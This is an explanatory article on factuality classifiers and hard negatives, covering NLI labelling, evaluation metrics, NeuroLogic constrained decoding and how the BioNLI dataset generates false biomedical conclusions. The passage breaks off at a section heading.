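# Constrained Decoding as a Source of Hard Negatives for Factuality Classifiers

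## What does a factuality classifier decide, and what makes a negative hard?

A factuality classifier is a model that takes a source text and a sentence and decides whether the source supports the sentence. Researchers also call it a consistency checker or a hallucination detector. Such classifiers are needed because language models can write fluent sentences that the source doesn't support. In their survey *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) put the share of summaries with such errors at about 30% for the best summarisers of the time.

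Developers need examples to train a factuality classifier and others to test it, but sentences that are wrong and look right are hard to find. Constrained decoding is one way to produce them. It forces a language model to use or avoid certain words as it writes, and a model that has to fit awkward words into a smooth sentence can write something the source does not support.

### Premise and hypothesis

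Most of the vocabulary comes from an older task, natural language inference (NLI), which is to decide whether one text, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. Roughly, the hypothesis follows if a person who read the premise would conclude that it is most likely true, which is a looser standard than in logic. The order of the texts matters, since "the drug halved the fever" entails "the drug lowered the fever", but not the reverse. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (2015) introduced a large set of sentence pairs labeled as entailment, contradiction or independence. In factuality checking, the source is the premise, the sentence under test is the hypothesis, and the labels become supported, contradicted and unsupported.

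Suppose, as a running example, that a source reports: "Compound K lowered the activity of enzyme M. Enzyme M did not change the level of compound K."

| Hypothesis | Case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compound K reduced the activity of enzyme M. | Supported | It rewords the first sentence of the source. |
| Enzyme M lowered the level of compound K. | Contradicted | It swaps the roles, and the second sentence of the source rules that out. |
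| Compound K lowered the activity of enzyme M by blocking its active site. | Unsupported | The source gives no mechanism. |

The swapped sentence counts as contradicted only because the source reports on the reverse effect. Without the source's second sentence, the swapped version would be merely unsupported, since two substances can lower each other. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) ran into the same difficulty with the claim "Shakira is Canadian" in *FEVER*, a dataset of 185,445 claims that people checked against Wikipedia. Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer, but people can hold two citizenships, so the guidelines told annotators to choose "not enough info" unless they found something more explicit.

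A classifier that only has to flag bad sentences doesn't need to distinguish contradicted cases from neutral ones. Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022), in *FALSESUM*, merged the two into a single "non-entailment" label. Below, a *negative* is any hypothesis with a merged label like this, whether the source contradicts it or does not mention it.

### Support is not truth

A classifier that goes by the source should reject the sentence about the active site even if it is true, for example because another laboratory showed it last year. A supported sentence can also be false. If the samples in the source's experiment were mixed up and K has no effect on M, then "Compound K reduced the activity of enzyme M" would be false, but the source would still support it.

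In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define the two standards formally. Here R is the reference text and c is any single claim in an answer. Under the support standard, an answer fails if it contains some c that R does not entail (R ⊭ c). Under the truth standard, it fails if R contradicts some c (R ⊨ ¬c), or if some c is a specific, checkable claim that is false. R ⊭ c is the weaker condition, because a text can fail to entail a claim without contradicting it. The standards therefore differ on one kind of answer, a correct one that includes a true detail missing from R.

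The difference is large in practice. Valjakka and colleagues collected 900 answers that three small language models gave to quiz-style questions, had people label them for truth, and ran an 11-billion-parameter NLI model on them with the short reference answer as premise. For each of the three answering models, at least 98% of the NLI model's errors were answers that it flagged but the human annotator accepted. This result is poor only by the truth standard. An NLI model can't tell a true addition from a false one, and it doesn't need to when checking summaries, because only the source matters there.

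How often an unsupported addition is also false depends on what one counts. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) introduced the terms "intrinsic" for errors that distort the source's information and "extrinsic" for additions to it. It found that over 90% of the extrinsic additions in its summaries were erroneous. Li and colleagues, however, cite findings that more than half of the names and other entities that summarisers added were factual. Being unsupported is therefore not a reliable sign of being false, and a dataset that labels one should not be read as a test of the other.

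### Three ways to build a classifier

An encoder is a neural network that takes in a whole text at once and outputs numbers rather than text. Developers fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled pairs of premise and hypothesis until the numbers serve as probabilities for the three cases. HallDetect, the system Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) present in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, uses an encoder with 435 million parameters that fits in less than a gigabyte of graphics memory. It splits a response into single claims and compares each claim with pieces of the source of several sizes. A claim's score is the highest probability of support from any piece minus the highest probability of contradiction from any piece. A well-supported claim scores near 1 and a contradicted one near −1. The active-site sentence should score near 0, because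 no piece of the source supports or contradicts that detail.

Small specialised language models write text, but their developers train them for this one job. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train one to list the passages in a claim that the source doesn't support; if the list is empty, the claim passes. Human labels are scarce, so developers often have a stronger model write the training examples for such detectors, as with MiniCheck, a compact fact-checker from 2024. MiniCheck also comes in an encoder version, so the boundary between these models and encoders is not strict.

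The third option is to give a large general-purpose model, with no special training, the source, the claim and an instruction to judge. Yang and colleagues describe this as effective but too expensive and slow for many uses. The verdict also depends on the wording of the instruction. Valjakka and colleagues measured two models' agreement with human labels on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they changed their prompt from asking about support to asking about truth, agreement on one set of answers rose from 0.31 to 0.78 for GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, but only from 0.71 to 0.76 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The two models evidently applied different standards to the same first prompt.

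### Easy negatives and hard ones

Any classifier will reject the hypothesis "The flood damaged four bridges" when given the K and M source, and so would a crude program that counts shared words. But that program would rank the false, swapped sentence, "Enzyme M lowered the level of compound K", above the supported one. All eight words of the swapped sentence occur in the source, while only seven words of the supported sentence do, because it has "reduced" where the source has "lowered".

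The swapped sentence is a hard negative, meaning that it is so close to a supported sentence in wording and topic that a classifier tends to accept it. How hard a negative is depends on the classifier, so a sentence that fools a word counter may be easy for a large model to reject. But *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) notes that NLI-based checkers can also go wrong when a hallucination stays on the source's topic.

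Easy negatives do harm in training as well as in testing. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, trained the same encoder several times on scientific claims and changed only how they made the "not enough information" examples. In one version they paired claims with random, irrelevant passages. In another they used near-misses, passages that shared many words with the claim but did not settle it. They then tested the encoders on 54 near-misses confirmed by human annotators. The encoder trained on random passages labelled 22% of them as insufficient and 57% as support, while the one trained on near-misses labelled 69% as insufficient. The test set is small, but the interval around the 69% figure runs from 59% to 79%, well above 22%. The encoder trained on random passages seems to have learned to detect a change of subject.

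Larger models show a milder form of this. Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, point out that false claims in scientific benchmarks usually alter one prominent detail, such as a number or a name, so a checker could score well by looking up only that detail. They built claims whose most prominent part the evidence supports, with the error in a less obvious part, often in how several findings fit together. All eight commercial models they tested rejected fewer of these claims. On clinical trial reports, GPT-5.4 dropped from 94% to 89%, and Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash from 87% to 74%. *SIN-Bench* (2026), which tests models on scientific papers with figures, found a much steeper drop. Models scored almost perfectly on clearly irrelevant evidence, but the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 42% on near-misses. Some near-misses were merely ambiguous, though, so part of the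 drop may reflect debatable labels.

Near-misses in general are prone to debatable labels, because the closer a negative comes to a supported sentence, the more likely it is to be supported itself. Qiu and colleagues had two people check 250 automatically built near-misses, and 10.8% were not valid examples of insufficient evidence.

A negative can also be easy for reasons unrelated to the source. If the false sentences in a dataset are longer than the true ones, or use certain words more often, a classifier can learn those patterns instead of comparing each sentence with its source. Utama and colleagues therefore want supported and unsupported sentences to be indistinguishable in style, length and vocabulary. The standard check is a hypothesis-only baseline, a classifier trained on the sentences without their sources. If it beats chance, the wording alone helps predict the label.

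### Reading recall on negatives

The figure that matters most for hard negatives is recall on negatives, the share of labelled negatives that a classifier rejects:

recall on negatives = negatives rejected ÷ all negatives

Recall on negatives doesn't show by itself whether a classifier is useful, because a program that rejects every sentence has a recall of 100%. In a test with 100 negatives and 100 supported sentences, a classifier that rejects 90 of the negatives and 10 of the supported sentences has a recall of 90% and an error rate of 10% on supported sentences. A second classifier that rejects 95 negatives and 60 supported sentences has higher recall, but hardly anyone would want to use it because it rejects most of the supported sentences.

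This happens in practice. In one configuration, on news summaries, Oukelmoun and colleagues report a recall of 1.000 and a precision of 0.580 for HallDetect. Precision is the share of flagged responses that deserve the flag, so 42 of every 100 flagged summaries were faithful. They deliberately chose a strict rule that flags the whole response if a single claim scores zero or less. That may be sensible for an audit, where missing an error is worse than raising a false alarm.

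Precision also has a drawback, because it depends on the ratio of negatives to supported sentences in the test set. Suppose the first classifier above, which flags 90% of negatives and 10% of supported sentences, is tested on 1,000 supported sentences instead of 100. It now flags 90 negatives and 100 supported sentences, so its precision falls from 90% to 47%. Its error rate on supported sentences stays at 10%, so that rate is better to report alongside recall.

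Published scores for large models should be read the same way. In a test by Liu and colleagues on scientific charts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 95% of the ordinary false claims but accepted only 53% of the supported ones. When Liu and colleagues told Gemini 3.0 Flash to be stricter, it rejected more of both the hard negatives and the supported claims, which brought its balance of errors closer to Claude's. They conclude that the two models differ mainly in how strict they are, not in how well they distinguish supported claims from unsupported ones. Qiu and colleagues saw something similar in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Without fine-tuning, it caught 96% of their confirmed near-misses, but on the wider test it answered "not enough information" 45% of the time, when the correct share was about 35%.

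### How a language model chooses its words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the input x and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole sentence y is the product of these, or, in the form that programs use, a sum of logarithms:

log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Choosing the most likely token at every step does not always produce the most likely sentence. Suppose that after "Compound K" the model gives "lowered" a probability of 0.5 and "reduced" 0.4, but the best continuation of "lowered" has a probability of 0.4 and the best continuation of "reduced" 0.9. The sentence with "reduced" is more likely overall, at 0.36 to 0.20, but a program that chose "lowered" at the first step would never find it. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial sentences at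 each step. With a beam of two, it extends both, ranks all the extensions by their summed log probabilities, keeps the best two and repeats. It can still miss the best sentence, because it never returns to a partial sentence it has dropped.

Constrained decoding interferes with this ranking by adding conditions, such as words that the finished sentence must contain, so a sentence with a lower sum can be chosen over a likelier one. BioNLI, a biomedical dataset from 2022, contains false conclusions that a language model generated under conditions of this kind.

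## How does NeuroLogic Decoding get chosen words into fluent text?

BioNLI's false conclusions came from a constrained decoding algorithm called NeuroLogic Decoding, which Lu, West and colleagues (2020) presented in *NEUROLOGIC DECODING*. The algorithm changes only the search for a sentence. The model is unchanged, so it gives each next token the same probability as before.

Models do not always follow conditions in a prompt, although prompting would be simpler. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested prompts that forbade a single word. The model still wrote the word in 5% of samples when its probability before the ban was below 0.2, and in 44% when it was 0.8 or more. A decoding program can prevent this by blocking the token. Fine-tuning does not always make a model meet the conditions either. Lu and colleagues report that GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, still added extra ingredients after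 fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of recipes.

### Writing the conditions as logic

The building block is a predicate, a statement that is true or false of a given text. D(a, y) is true if the phrase a occurs somewhere in the sentence y:

D(a, y) ≡ there is a position i such that yᵢ … yᵢ₊|ₐ|₋₁ = a

Here |a| is the number of tokens in the phrase. D(a, y) denotes a required phrase and ¬D(a, y) a forbidden one. Researchers call the second a negative constraint, but "ban" avoids confusion with negatives in the sense of unsupported sentences.

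A clause joins requirements and bans with "or", and the finished sentence has to satisfy every clause. Logicians call this arrangement conjunctive normal form, and any formula of propositional logic can take it. For a sentence about compound K and enzyme M, a user might set four clauses:

- C₁ = D("compound K", y)
- C₂ = D("enzyme M", y)
- C₃ = D("lowered", y) ∨ D("reduced", y)
- C₄ = ¬D("may", y)

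An "or", as in C₃, lets the model choose between synonyms, or between inflections such as "lower" and "lowers", whereas most earlier methods accepted only a list of phrases that all had to appear.

Let Cᵢ be 1 if a clause holds and 0 if it fails, and let L be the number of clauses. The ideal output is the most probable sentence for which the Cᵢ add up to L. Lu and colleagues replace that strict demand with a penalty λ′ for each clause that fails:

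ŷ = argmax over y of [ P(y | x) − λ′ Σᵢ (1 − Cᵢ) ]

Because a probability never exceeds 1, any λ′ above 1 makes satisfying one more clause outweigh every possible gain in probability. Probability then only decides between sentences that satisfy equally many clauses. No program can compare all possible sentences, so NeuroLogic uses a modified beam search to look for a good one. The details of that search greatly affect how well the result reads.

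### Which clauses can still change

While a sentence is unfinished, some clauses have been settled for good and others have not. NeuroLogic assigns each clause one of four states.

| State | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversibly unsatisfied | The clause fails, but a required phrase could still appear. | C₂ after "Compound K lowered" |
| Irreversibly unsatisfied | The clause fails and consists only of bans. | C₄ after "Compound K may" |
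| Reversibly satisfied | The clause holds only because a forbidden phrase has not appeared. | C₄ after "Compound K lowered" |
| Irreversibly satisfied | A required phrase has appeared. | C₁ and C₃ after "Compound K lowered" |

A clause that mixes a ban and a requirement can pass through several of these states. For example, ¬D("activity", y) ∨ D("lowered", y) means that a sentence containing "activity" must also contain "lowered". The clause starts out reversibly satisfied. If the model writes "activity", the clause becomes reversibly unsatisfied, and if the model then writes "lowered", it becomes irreversibly satisfied.

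NeuroLogic stores the phrases in two prefix tries to avoid searching every partial sentence for every phrase at each step. A prefix trie is a tree in which phrases that begin with the same tokens share a branch, so the program can follow a phrase down the tree as its tokens are generated. One trie holds required phrases that have not yet appeared, from all clauses in a reversible state. The other holds forbidden phrases that have not appeared, from clauses that are reversibly satisfied.

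When a required phrase is complete, the program removes everything belonging to its clause from both tries, because the clause will stay satisfied whatever text follows. When a forbidden phrase appears, the program removes only that phrase from the tries. If that was the last unbroken ban keeping the clause satisfied, the clause becomes unsatisfied, and it can be satisfied again only if it also contains a required phrase.

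### One step, worked by hand

With a beam of k partial sentences and a vocabulary of |V| tokens, each step produces k × |V| candidates. NeuroLogic reduces them to k by pruning, grouping and selecting.

Pruning removes every candidate with a clause it can no longer satisfy, along with any candidate outside the top α in probability or the top β in number of satisfied clauses, where α and β are settings. A plain ban is therefore strict, since pruning removes any partial sentence that breaks it, but a sentence can still end without a required phrase.

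NeuroLogic Decoding groups the surviving candidates by which clauses they have irreversibly satisfied. Without this grouping, the beam would soon fill with probable sentences that had met the easy clauses but would be less likely to meet the hard ones later.

Selecting ranks the candidates within each group by a score. In the notation of the 2021 follow-up to the paper, it is

score = log P(y₁ … yₜ | x) + λ · max ( |â| / |a| )

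The maximum runs over the required phrases in unsatisfied clauses, and â is the part of the phrase a that the end of the partial sentence already matches. If the phrase is "apple tree" and the partial sentence ends in "apple", the second term is λ × ½. The program then fills the beam in rounds, taking the best candidate from each group, starting with the group whose best candidate scores highest. At the end it returns the highest-scoring sentence among those that satisfy the most clauses.

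Now take the four clauses above, a beam of two and λ = 1, and treat each word as a token. Suppose the beam holds "Compound K lowered", with a log probability of −1.20, and "Compound K thus", with −1.00. The probabilities are invented, and α and β are generous enough to remove nothing. The five likeliest extensions are these:

| Candidate | Probability of the new word | Log probability of the whole | Irreversibly satisfied | Bonus | Score |
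|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compound K thus **may** | 0.45 | −1.80 | C₁ | – | pruned |
| Compound K lowered **the** | 0.50 | −1.89 | C₁, C₃ | 0 | −1.89 |
| Compound K lowered **enzyme** | 0.35 | −2.25 | C₁, C₃ | 0.5 | −1.75 |
| Compound K thus **inhibited** | 0.25 | −2.39 | C₁ | 0 | −2.39 |
| Compound K thus **reduced** | 0.15 | −2.90 | C₁, C₃ | 0 | −2.90 |

Ordinary beam search would keep the two most probable candidates, "Compound K thus may" and "Compound K lowered the", but NeuroLogic keeps neither. Pruning removes the first because "may" violates C₄. In the group that has satisfied C₁ and C₃, "lowered enzyme" ranks above "lowered the" because it receives 0.5 for containing half of the phrase "enzyme M". The second place in the beam goes to "thus inhibited", the only candidate in the other group. "Lowered the" has a higher score, but its group has already filled a place.

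At the next step, the model can complete "enzyme M" and satisfy C₂. But the dropped candidate was the natural beginning of "Compound K lowered the activity of enzyme M", a sentence the source supports. A larger beam might have kept it. With this beam, the model must continue from "Compound K lowered enzyme M", and "activity" is only one of the words that would fit next.

### What the search costs

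Running the model takes nearly all of the computing time in decoding, so the methods can be compared fairly by the number of partial sentences each extends at every step. Below, N is the sentence length, k the beam width and C the number of constraints.

| Method | Beams | Running time | Partial sentences per step, for k = 5 and C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained beam search (2017) | One for each subset of constraints | O(Nk2ᶜ) | 5,120 |
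| Grid beam search (2017) | One for each number of constraints met | O(NkC) | 55 |
| Dynamic beam allocation (2018) | One, with its places shared out | O(Nk) | 5 |
| NeuroLogic Decoding (2020) | One, filled from groups | O(Nk) | 5 |

Hokamp and Liu (2017), in *Lexically Constrained Decoding for Sequence Generation Using Grid Beam Search*, designed their method for translators who correct part of a machine translation and want the rest to adapt. Their beams form a grid, with one column per time step and one row per number of constraint tokens covered. A partial sentence can stay in its row by adding a word the model generates freely, or move up a row by starting or continuing a required phrase. It must finish any phrase it starts. In a simulation with three rounds of corrections, the English–German translations rose from 18 to 44 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference text,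 partly because the corrections came from that text.

The grid needs more computation with every added constraint. *Fast Lexically Constrained Decoding with Dynamic Beam Allocation for Neural Machine Translation* (Post and Vilar, 2018) removed this dependence by dividing a single beam among the rows. NeuroLogic has the same running time, but it groups candidates by *which* clauses they satisfy, while the two earlier methods group them only by how many.

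The difference matters because grid beam search makes partial sentences compete when they have used the same number of required words, whichever words those are. A partial sentence that has used a rare required word is usually less probable than one that has used a common word. Papay and Klinger (2026) show in *Making Grid Beam Search Less Greedy* that rare words therefore tend to come last. They had a small model write 1,000 sentences, each with five randomly chosen words. Under grid beam search, a word's frequency and its place in the order had a correlation of −0.10, a small but clear effect. Constrained beam search showed no significant correlation. With more natural sets of words and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the correlation under grid beam search was −0.28.

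Their remedy, fair grid beam search, subtracts from each candidate's score an estimate of how improbable its remaining words are. This brought the correlation on the natural sets down to −0.06 and found more probable sentences in about the same time. Papay and Klinger didn't test NeuroLogic. Its grouping should weaken the bias, since candidates in one group have settled the same clauses. Grouping can't remove the bias entirely, because there may be more groups than places in the beam, and the groups with the highest scores get places first.

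In sentences about who acts on whom, the order of the names can change the meaning. If a search tends to put the more common of two names first, that name will more often be the subject.

### Results on CommonGen

Lu and colleagues tested the method mainly on CommonGen, a benchmark that gives a model about four everyday concepts, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and asks for a sentence that uses them all. Coverage is the average share of the concepts that appear in any inflection. These are results from 2020, on models that are tiny by current standards:

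| Model | Ordinary beam search | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned on the task | 82.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-2, without fine-tuning | 8.3% | 96.0% |
| T5-Large, fine-tuned | 89.7% | 98.5% |
| BART, fine-tuned | 95.0% | 98.7% |

Earlier methods had already reached high coverage, so NeuroLogic's main advance was including the chosen words without making the text worse. On the fine-tuned GPT-2, grid beam search reached 97.2% coverage and dynamic beam allocation 97.4%, but their BLEU scores were 16.8 and 18.6. Ordinary beam search scored 24.7 and NeuroLogic 26.7.

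Newer models follow instructions much better, which narrows the case for constrained decoding. *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era* (2024) compared NeuroLogic with plain prompting on Mistral 7B, an open model trained to follow instructions. When the output had to be one to ten words long, the model complied 76% of the time with prompting and 37% with NeuroLogic. NeuroLogic did better when the output had to be two or three sentences long. However, a length limit is an odd test for a method designed to control which words and phrases appear.

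### Looking ahead

NeuroLogic's bonus begins only once the first token of a required phrase has been generated, so it can't favour an earlier word that would lead to the phrase. *NEUROLOGIC A\*esque Decoding* (Lu, Welleck et al., 2021) illustrates this with the required word "snow". "Summer" may be the likelier next word, but "winter" makes "snow" much likelier a few words later.

Their version of the algorithm takes its name from A\*, a classic search method that adds an estimate of the future to the score so far. For each candidate, the program lets the model write on for ℓ tokens, in the simplest version by always taking the likeliest one. At each position along the way it checks how probable the required phrase would be there, and it keeps the highest value:

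p(a appears soon) = max over t′ from t to t + ℓ of P(a comes next | text before t′)

The method adds the logarithm of this value, multiplied by a weight λ₂, to the score. Looking five to seven tokens ahead worked best. Looking further ahead gave worse results, probably because the model's predictions of its own continuation become less reliable.

On CommonGen, lookahead mainly improved quality, since coverage was already high. With the fine-tuned GPT-2, it raised coverage from 97.7% to 97.8% and BLEU from 26.7 to 28.2. Given "cut", "piece", "use" and "wood", plain NeuroLogic produced "Piece of wood used for cutting", while the version with lookahead described a man cutting the wood with a circular saw. Coverage improved more on a harder task, writing a question that contains given keywords, where it rose from 90.6% to 100%.

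### Why bans are awkward

A ban is easier to satisfy than a requirement. Almost any token in the vocabulary respects a ban on "may", so C₄ holds from the first word. Zetsu, Arase and Kajiwara (2024) argue in *Edit-Constrained Decoding for Sentence Simplification* that this distorts the search. Probable candidates that have only avoided the forbidden words fill the beam early, and the required words are then hard to fit in. In their example, the model has to simplify a sentence about ageing artisans. The search can select the fragment "are old." because it contains the required "old", avoids everything forbidden and is short enough to be probable.

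The fix is to score a ban only at steps where the forbidden token is among the candidates. That token then gets a penalty and the other candidates do not. The new rules treat substitutions, where one word has to replace another, in a similar way. On three sets of sentences, these rules raised SARI, a 100-point measure of how well a simplification adds, keeps and deletes words, from 50.7 to 55.4, from 48.3 to 50.8 and from 49.3 to 52.3. The constraints in these runs came from the reference answers. The runs also changed several rules at once, so the results don't show how much of the gain is due to the treatment of bans.

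Bans can also block the wrong words. *Don't Say It!* (2026) had language models play Taboo in Italian, a game in which players describe something without using certain words. One version of the program removed every token related to a forbidden word before the model began. In one case the forbidden phrase contained the Italian words for "for" and "the", and the program blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and unrelated words that only began with the same letters. A second version checked each word once the model had finished writing it. This version had no violations in 194 games and left the rest of the vocabulary available.

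### Soft constraints and hard ones

NeuroLogic's requirements are soft, because a sentence that misses one loses points but can still be the output. A hard constraint rules such a sentence out altogether. In probabilistic terms, the aim is then to draw sentences from the model's own distribution after deleting every sentence that breaks the constraint:

P(y | constraint) ∝ P(y) if y satisfies the constraint, and 0 otherwise

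The usual shortcut is masking, which removes any next token that would immediately break the constraint, but this gives the wrong distribution. Suppose a model starts half its sentences with "The" and half with "In", and that 1% of the "The" sentences and 50% of the "In" sentences satisfy some constraint. About 98% of the sentences that satisfy the constraint therefore begin with "In". With masking, the model still starts with "The" half the time, because a valid ending exists after either word, and is then forced into endings it would hardly ever write.

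*Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs* (Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the model had to continue "The Fed says" using only words of five letters or fewer. Masking allowed "mortg" because it was within the limit, but the model then could not complete the word "mortgage".

Sequential Monte Carlo, the method they propose, handles this with weights. The program keeps a set of partial texts, called particles, and extends each by one token at a time. At each step, it multiplies a particle's weight by the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens. After "mortg" that total is tiny, because nearly all the probability is on the forbidden "age", so the particle's weight falls sharply. The program then copies particles with high weights and discards those with low weights. Because sequential Monte Carlo draws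 a sample instead of searching for the single most probable result, its outputs vary more than those of beam search.

*Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints* (Mousavi and Termehchy, 2023) compares the two approaches on CommonGen, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 without fine-tuning. In the table, "prompt" means a general instruction to use all the given words, without worked examples.

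| Method | Coverage | All words present | BLEU | Seconds per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 51.6% | 18.8% | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| NeuroLogic alone | 2.4% | 0% | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Prompt and NeuroLogic | 95.9% | 83.4% | 14.8 | 5.3 |
| Sequential Monte Carlo alone | 100% | 100% | 2.6 | 22.9 |
| Prompt and sequential Monte Carlo | 100% | 100% | 4.0 | 25.3 |

The soft method wrote better sentences in a fraction of the time, but the hard method always included every required word. Without a prompt, NeuroLogic's coverage was 2.4%, far below the 96.0% that Lu and colleagues got from GPT-2 without fine-tuning. Mousavi and Termehchy suggest that soft constraints depend on a model whose probabilities already suit the task, and they note that the original experiments used a fine-tuned model. Only some of those experiments did, so the gap must have another cause, perhaps the settings. NeuroLogic's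 coverage also depended heavily on the wording of the prompt, and was 9.4% when the prompt listed every permitted inflection in logical form.

Commercial systems now commonly use hard constraints, mostly to make a model produce valid computer formats. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, point out that these systems use masking, which can still produce invalid output. A model can keep opening brackets, each of them legal, until it runs out of tokens without closing any. They instead mask any token after which no valid ending fits in the remaining space. They also train a simpler statistical model to imitate the large one and use it to estimate how probable a valid ending is. With these changes, sequential Monte Carlo needs far fewer particles. Sun and Meel (2026), in *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation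 via HMMs*, report that existing methods still either distort the model's distribution or give up efficiency for the broad class of constraints they study. They propose an algorithm to avoid both problems.

### Strings and truth

Lu and colleagues built NeuroLogic partly to prevent invented content. In their recipe test, they required every ingredient on a list and banned all other known ingredients. Compared with ordinary beam search, NeuroLogic cut the number of invented ingredients from 14.3% to 0.6% of the number given, and raised coverage of the given ingredients from 86.5% to 95.8%. The survey by Li and colleagues also discusses constrained decoding as one way to make generated text more faithful to its source.

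NeuroLogic Decoding works for recipes because an invented ingredient is a word that should not be there, but many false statements contain no such word. In one CommonGen example from Lu, Welleck and colleagues, the required words were "dog", "scrub", "soap" and "water", and NeuroLogic produced "A dog is scrubbing his paws with soap and water". The sentence includes every required word but wrongly has the dog doing the scrubbing.

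*NeuroComparatives* (Howard, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran into the same limit on a larger scale. The team used NeuroLogic with a version of GPT-2 to generate 522 million comparisons between everyday things, such as planes and helicopters. They banned pronouns, certain connectives and other words to reduce invented content, and extended the algorithm so that clauses had to be met in a set order. The outputs still contradicted one another, and a separate classifier had to remove the contradictions. Human judges accepted as true 76.9% of a sample that had passed this classifier and the rule-based filters. The judges could also reject a comparison as vague or subjective, so the rest were not all false. A further classifier, trained on human verdicts, raised the figure to 90.1% by keeping only the best fifth.

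*ChopChop* (2025) defines a string constraint as a predicate that accepts some set of strings, and NeuroLogic's clauses fit that definition. D(a, y) compares a phrase with a sentence without using the source x. The source affects the search only through the model's probability P(y | x). A supported sentence will often be more probable, but the search has no term for support, and it accepts a less probable sentence when a clause requires it. In the worked example, "Compound K lowered the activity of enzyme M" satisfies all four clauses, but so does "Enzyme M lowered the level of compound K", which the source contradicts.

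## How do word constraints make a model write a false conclusion?

Bastan, Surdeanu and Balasubramanian (2022), in *BioNLI*, deliberately exploited this gap to produce sentences that read like the conclusion of a biomedical abstract but do not follow from the experiments it describes. Having experts write such sentences would be slow and expensive, so Bastan and colleagues took a model that had learned to write conclusions and required it to put the wrong molecules in the wrong roles.

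### Splitting an abstract in two

The raw material came from a dataset that Bastan, Shankar and colleagues (2022) describe in *SuMe*. They searched 1.1 million papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, for abstracts that end with a sentence containing a form of "conclude". That sentence became the conclusion, and the sentences before it, about 12 on average, became the evidence. A program called REACH then searched for a protein or chemical that regulates another. Finally, a classifier trained on 886 expert-labelled sentences kept the conclusions that explain why or how one affects the other, leaving about 22,000 abstracts.

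BioNLI uses the evidence as the premise and the conclusion as the hypothesis. It labels all 13,489 original pairs as supported, because experts wrote the conclusions and other scientists reviewed them. This assumption is reasonable but doesn't always hold. When five experts checked 125 examples from SuMe, they judged that 15% of the conclusions required background knowledge.

Each hypothesis also has role markers, which are short tags around the regulator and the regulated entity. With curly brackets in place of the tags, a sentence from the running example would look like this:

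{regulator: Compound K} lowered the activity of {regulated: enzyme M}.

REACH assigns the roles automatically and sometimes gets them wrong. The SuMe experts found the entities and their relation correct in 90% of the sample.

### Seven edits by rule

The simplest way to turn a conclusion into a negative is to edit it. BioNLI includes seven kinds of edit:

| Edit | What it does | Negatives |
|---|---|---|
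| Name swap | The two entities trade places, but the markers stay where they were. | 7,064 |
| Position swap | The two entities trade places and take their markers along. | 7,022 |
| Entity from the abstract | Another entity of the same type from the evidence replaces one of the two. | 116 |
| Entity from elsewhere | An entity of the same type that is not in the evidence replaces one of the two. | 5,574 |
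| Verb negation | A verb gains or loses a "not". | 3,042 |
| Number swap | A number from the evidence replaces one in the conclusion. | 1,472 |
| Antonym | A term such as "inhibition" becomes its opposite, such as "promotion". | 1,674 |

The first two edits produce the same sentence with different markers. A name swap gives "{regulator: Enzyme M} lowered the activity of {regulated: compound K}", and a position swap gives "{regulated: Enzyme M} lowered the activity of {regulator: compound K}".

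A rule changes only part of the sentence, so the result can be nonsense. One abstract in BioNLI is about ABA, a plant hormone that raises the pH inside cells. After the swap, its conclusion mentions a "pH-induced" increase in ABA, in an ungrammatical phrase. Bastan and colleagues suspected that classifiers would easily detect such simple edits, so they also had a language model write entire sentences.

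### Letting the model make its own mistakes

Bastan and colleagues trained T5-large on SuMe to read the evidence, write a conclusion about the two entities, and state whether the regulation was positive or negative. They divided the abstracts into five parts and trained the model five times, leaving out a different part each time. Each version then wrote conclusions only for the part it had not seen, since it might otherwise have repeated the real conclusion from memory.

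Models trained this way make many mistakes even without constraints. Three experts read 100 conclusions by the best model in the SuMe experiments, another T5 variant, and found that the evidence supported only 53% of them. One way to get negatives is therefore to let the model write freely and collect its mistakes. BioNLI's unconstrained variant keeps a sentence if it meets three conditions:

- It contains both entities.
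- The model stated the wrong relation.
- The sentence scores below 0.45 on BLEURT when compared with the real conclusion.

BLEURT measures how similar a sentence is to a reference. Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) trained its encoder first on millions of altered Wikipedia sentences and then on human ratings, so that it would respond to meaning as well as to shared words. But BLEURT compares the new sentence only with the reference, here the original conclusion, so a true sentence about another finding in the abstract could also get a low score.

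The cut-off isn't very strict, either. In the SuMe experiments, the five models' average scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.48, and outputs with the wrong relation averaged about 0.45. If BioNLI's model scored similarly, the cut-off would be near the middle of the outputs it was meant to filter. The wrong relation is probably better evidence than the cut-off that a sentence is false. The unconstrained variant produced 216 negatives in total.

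### Turning a relation into a string

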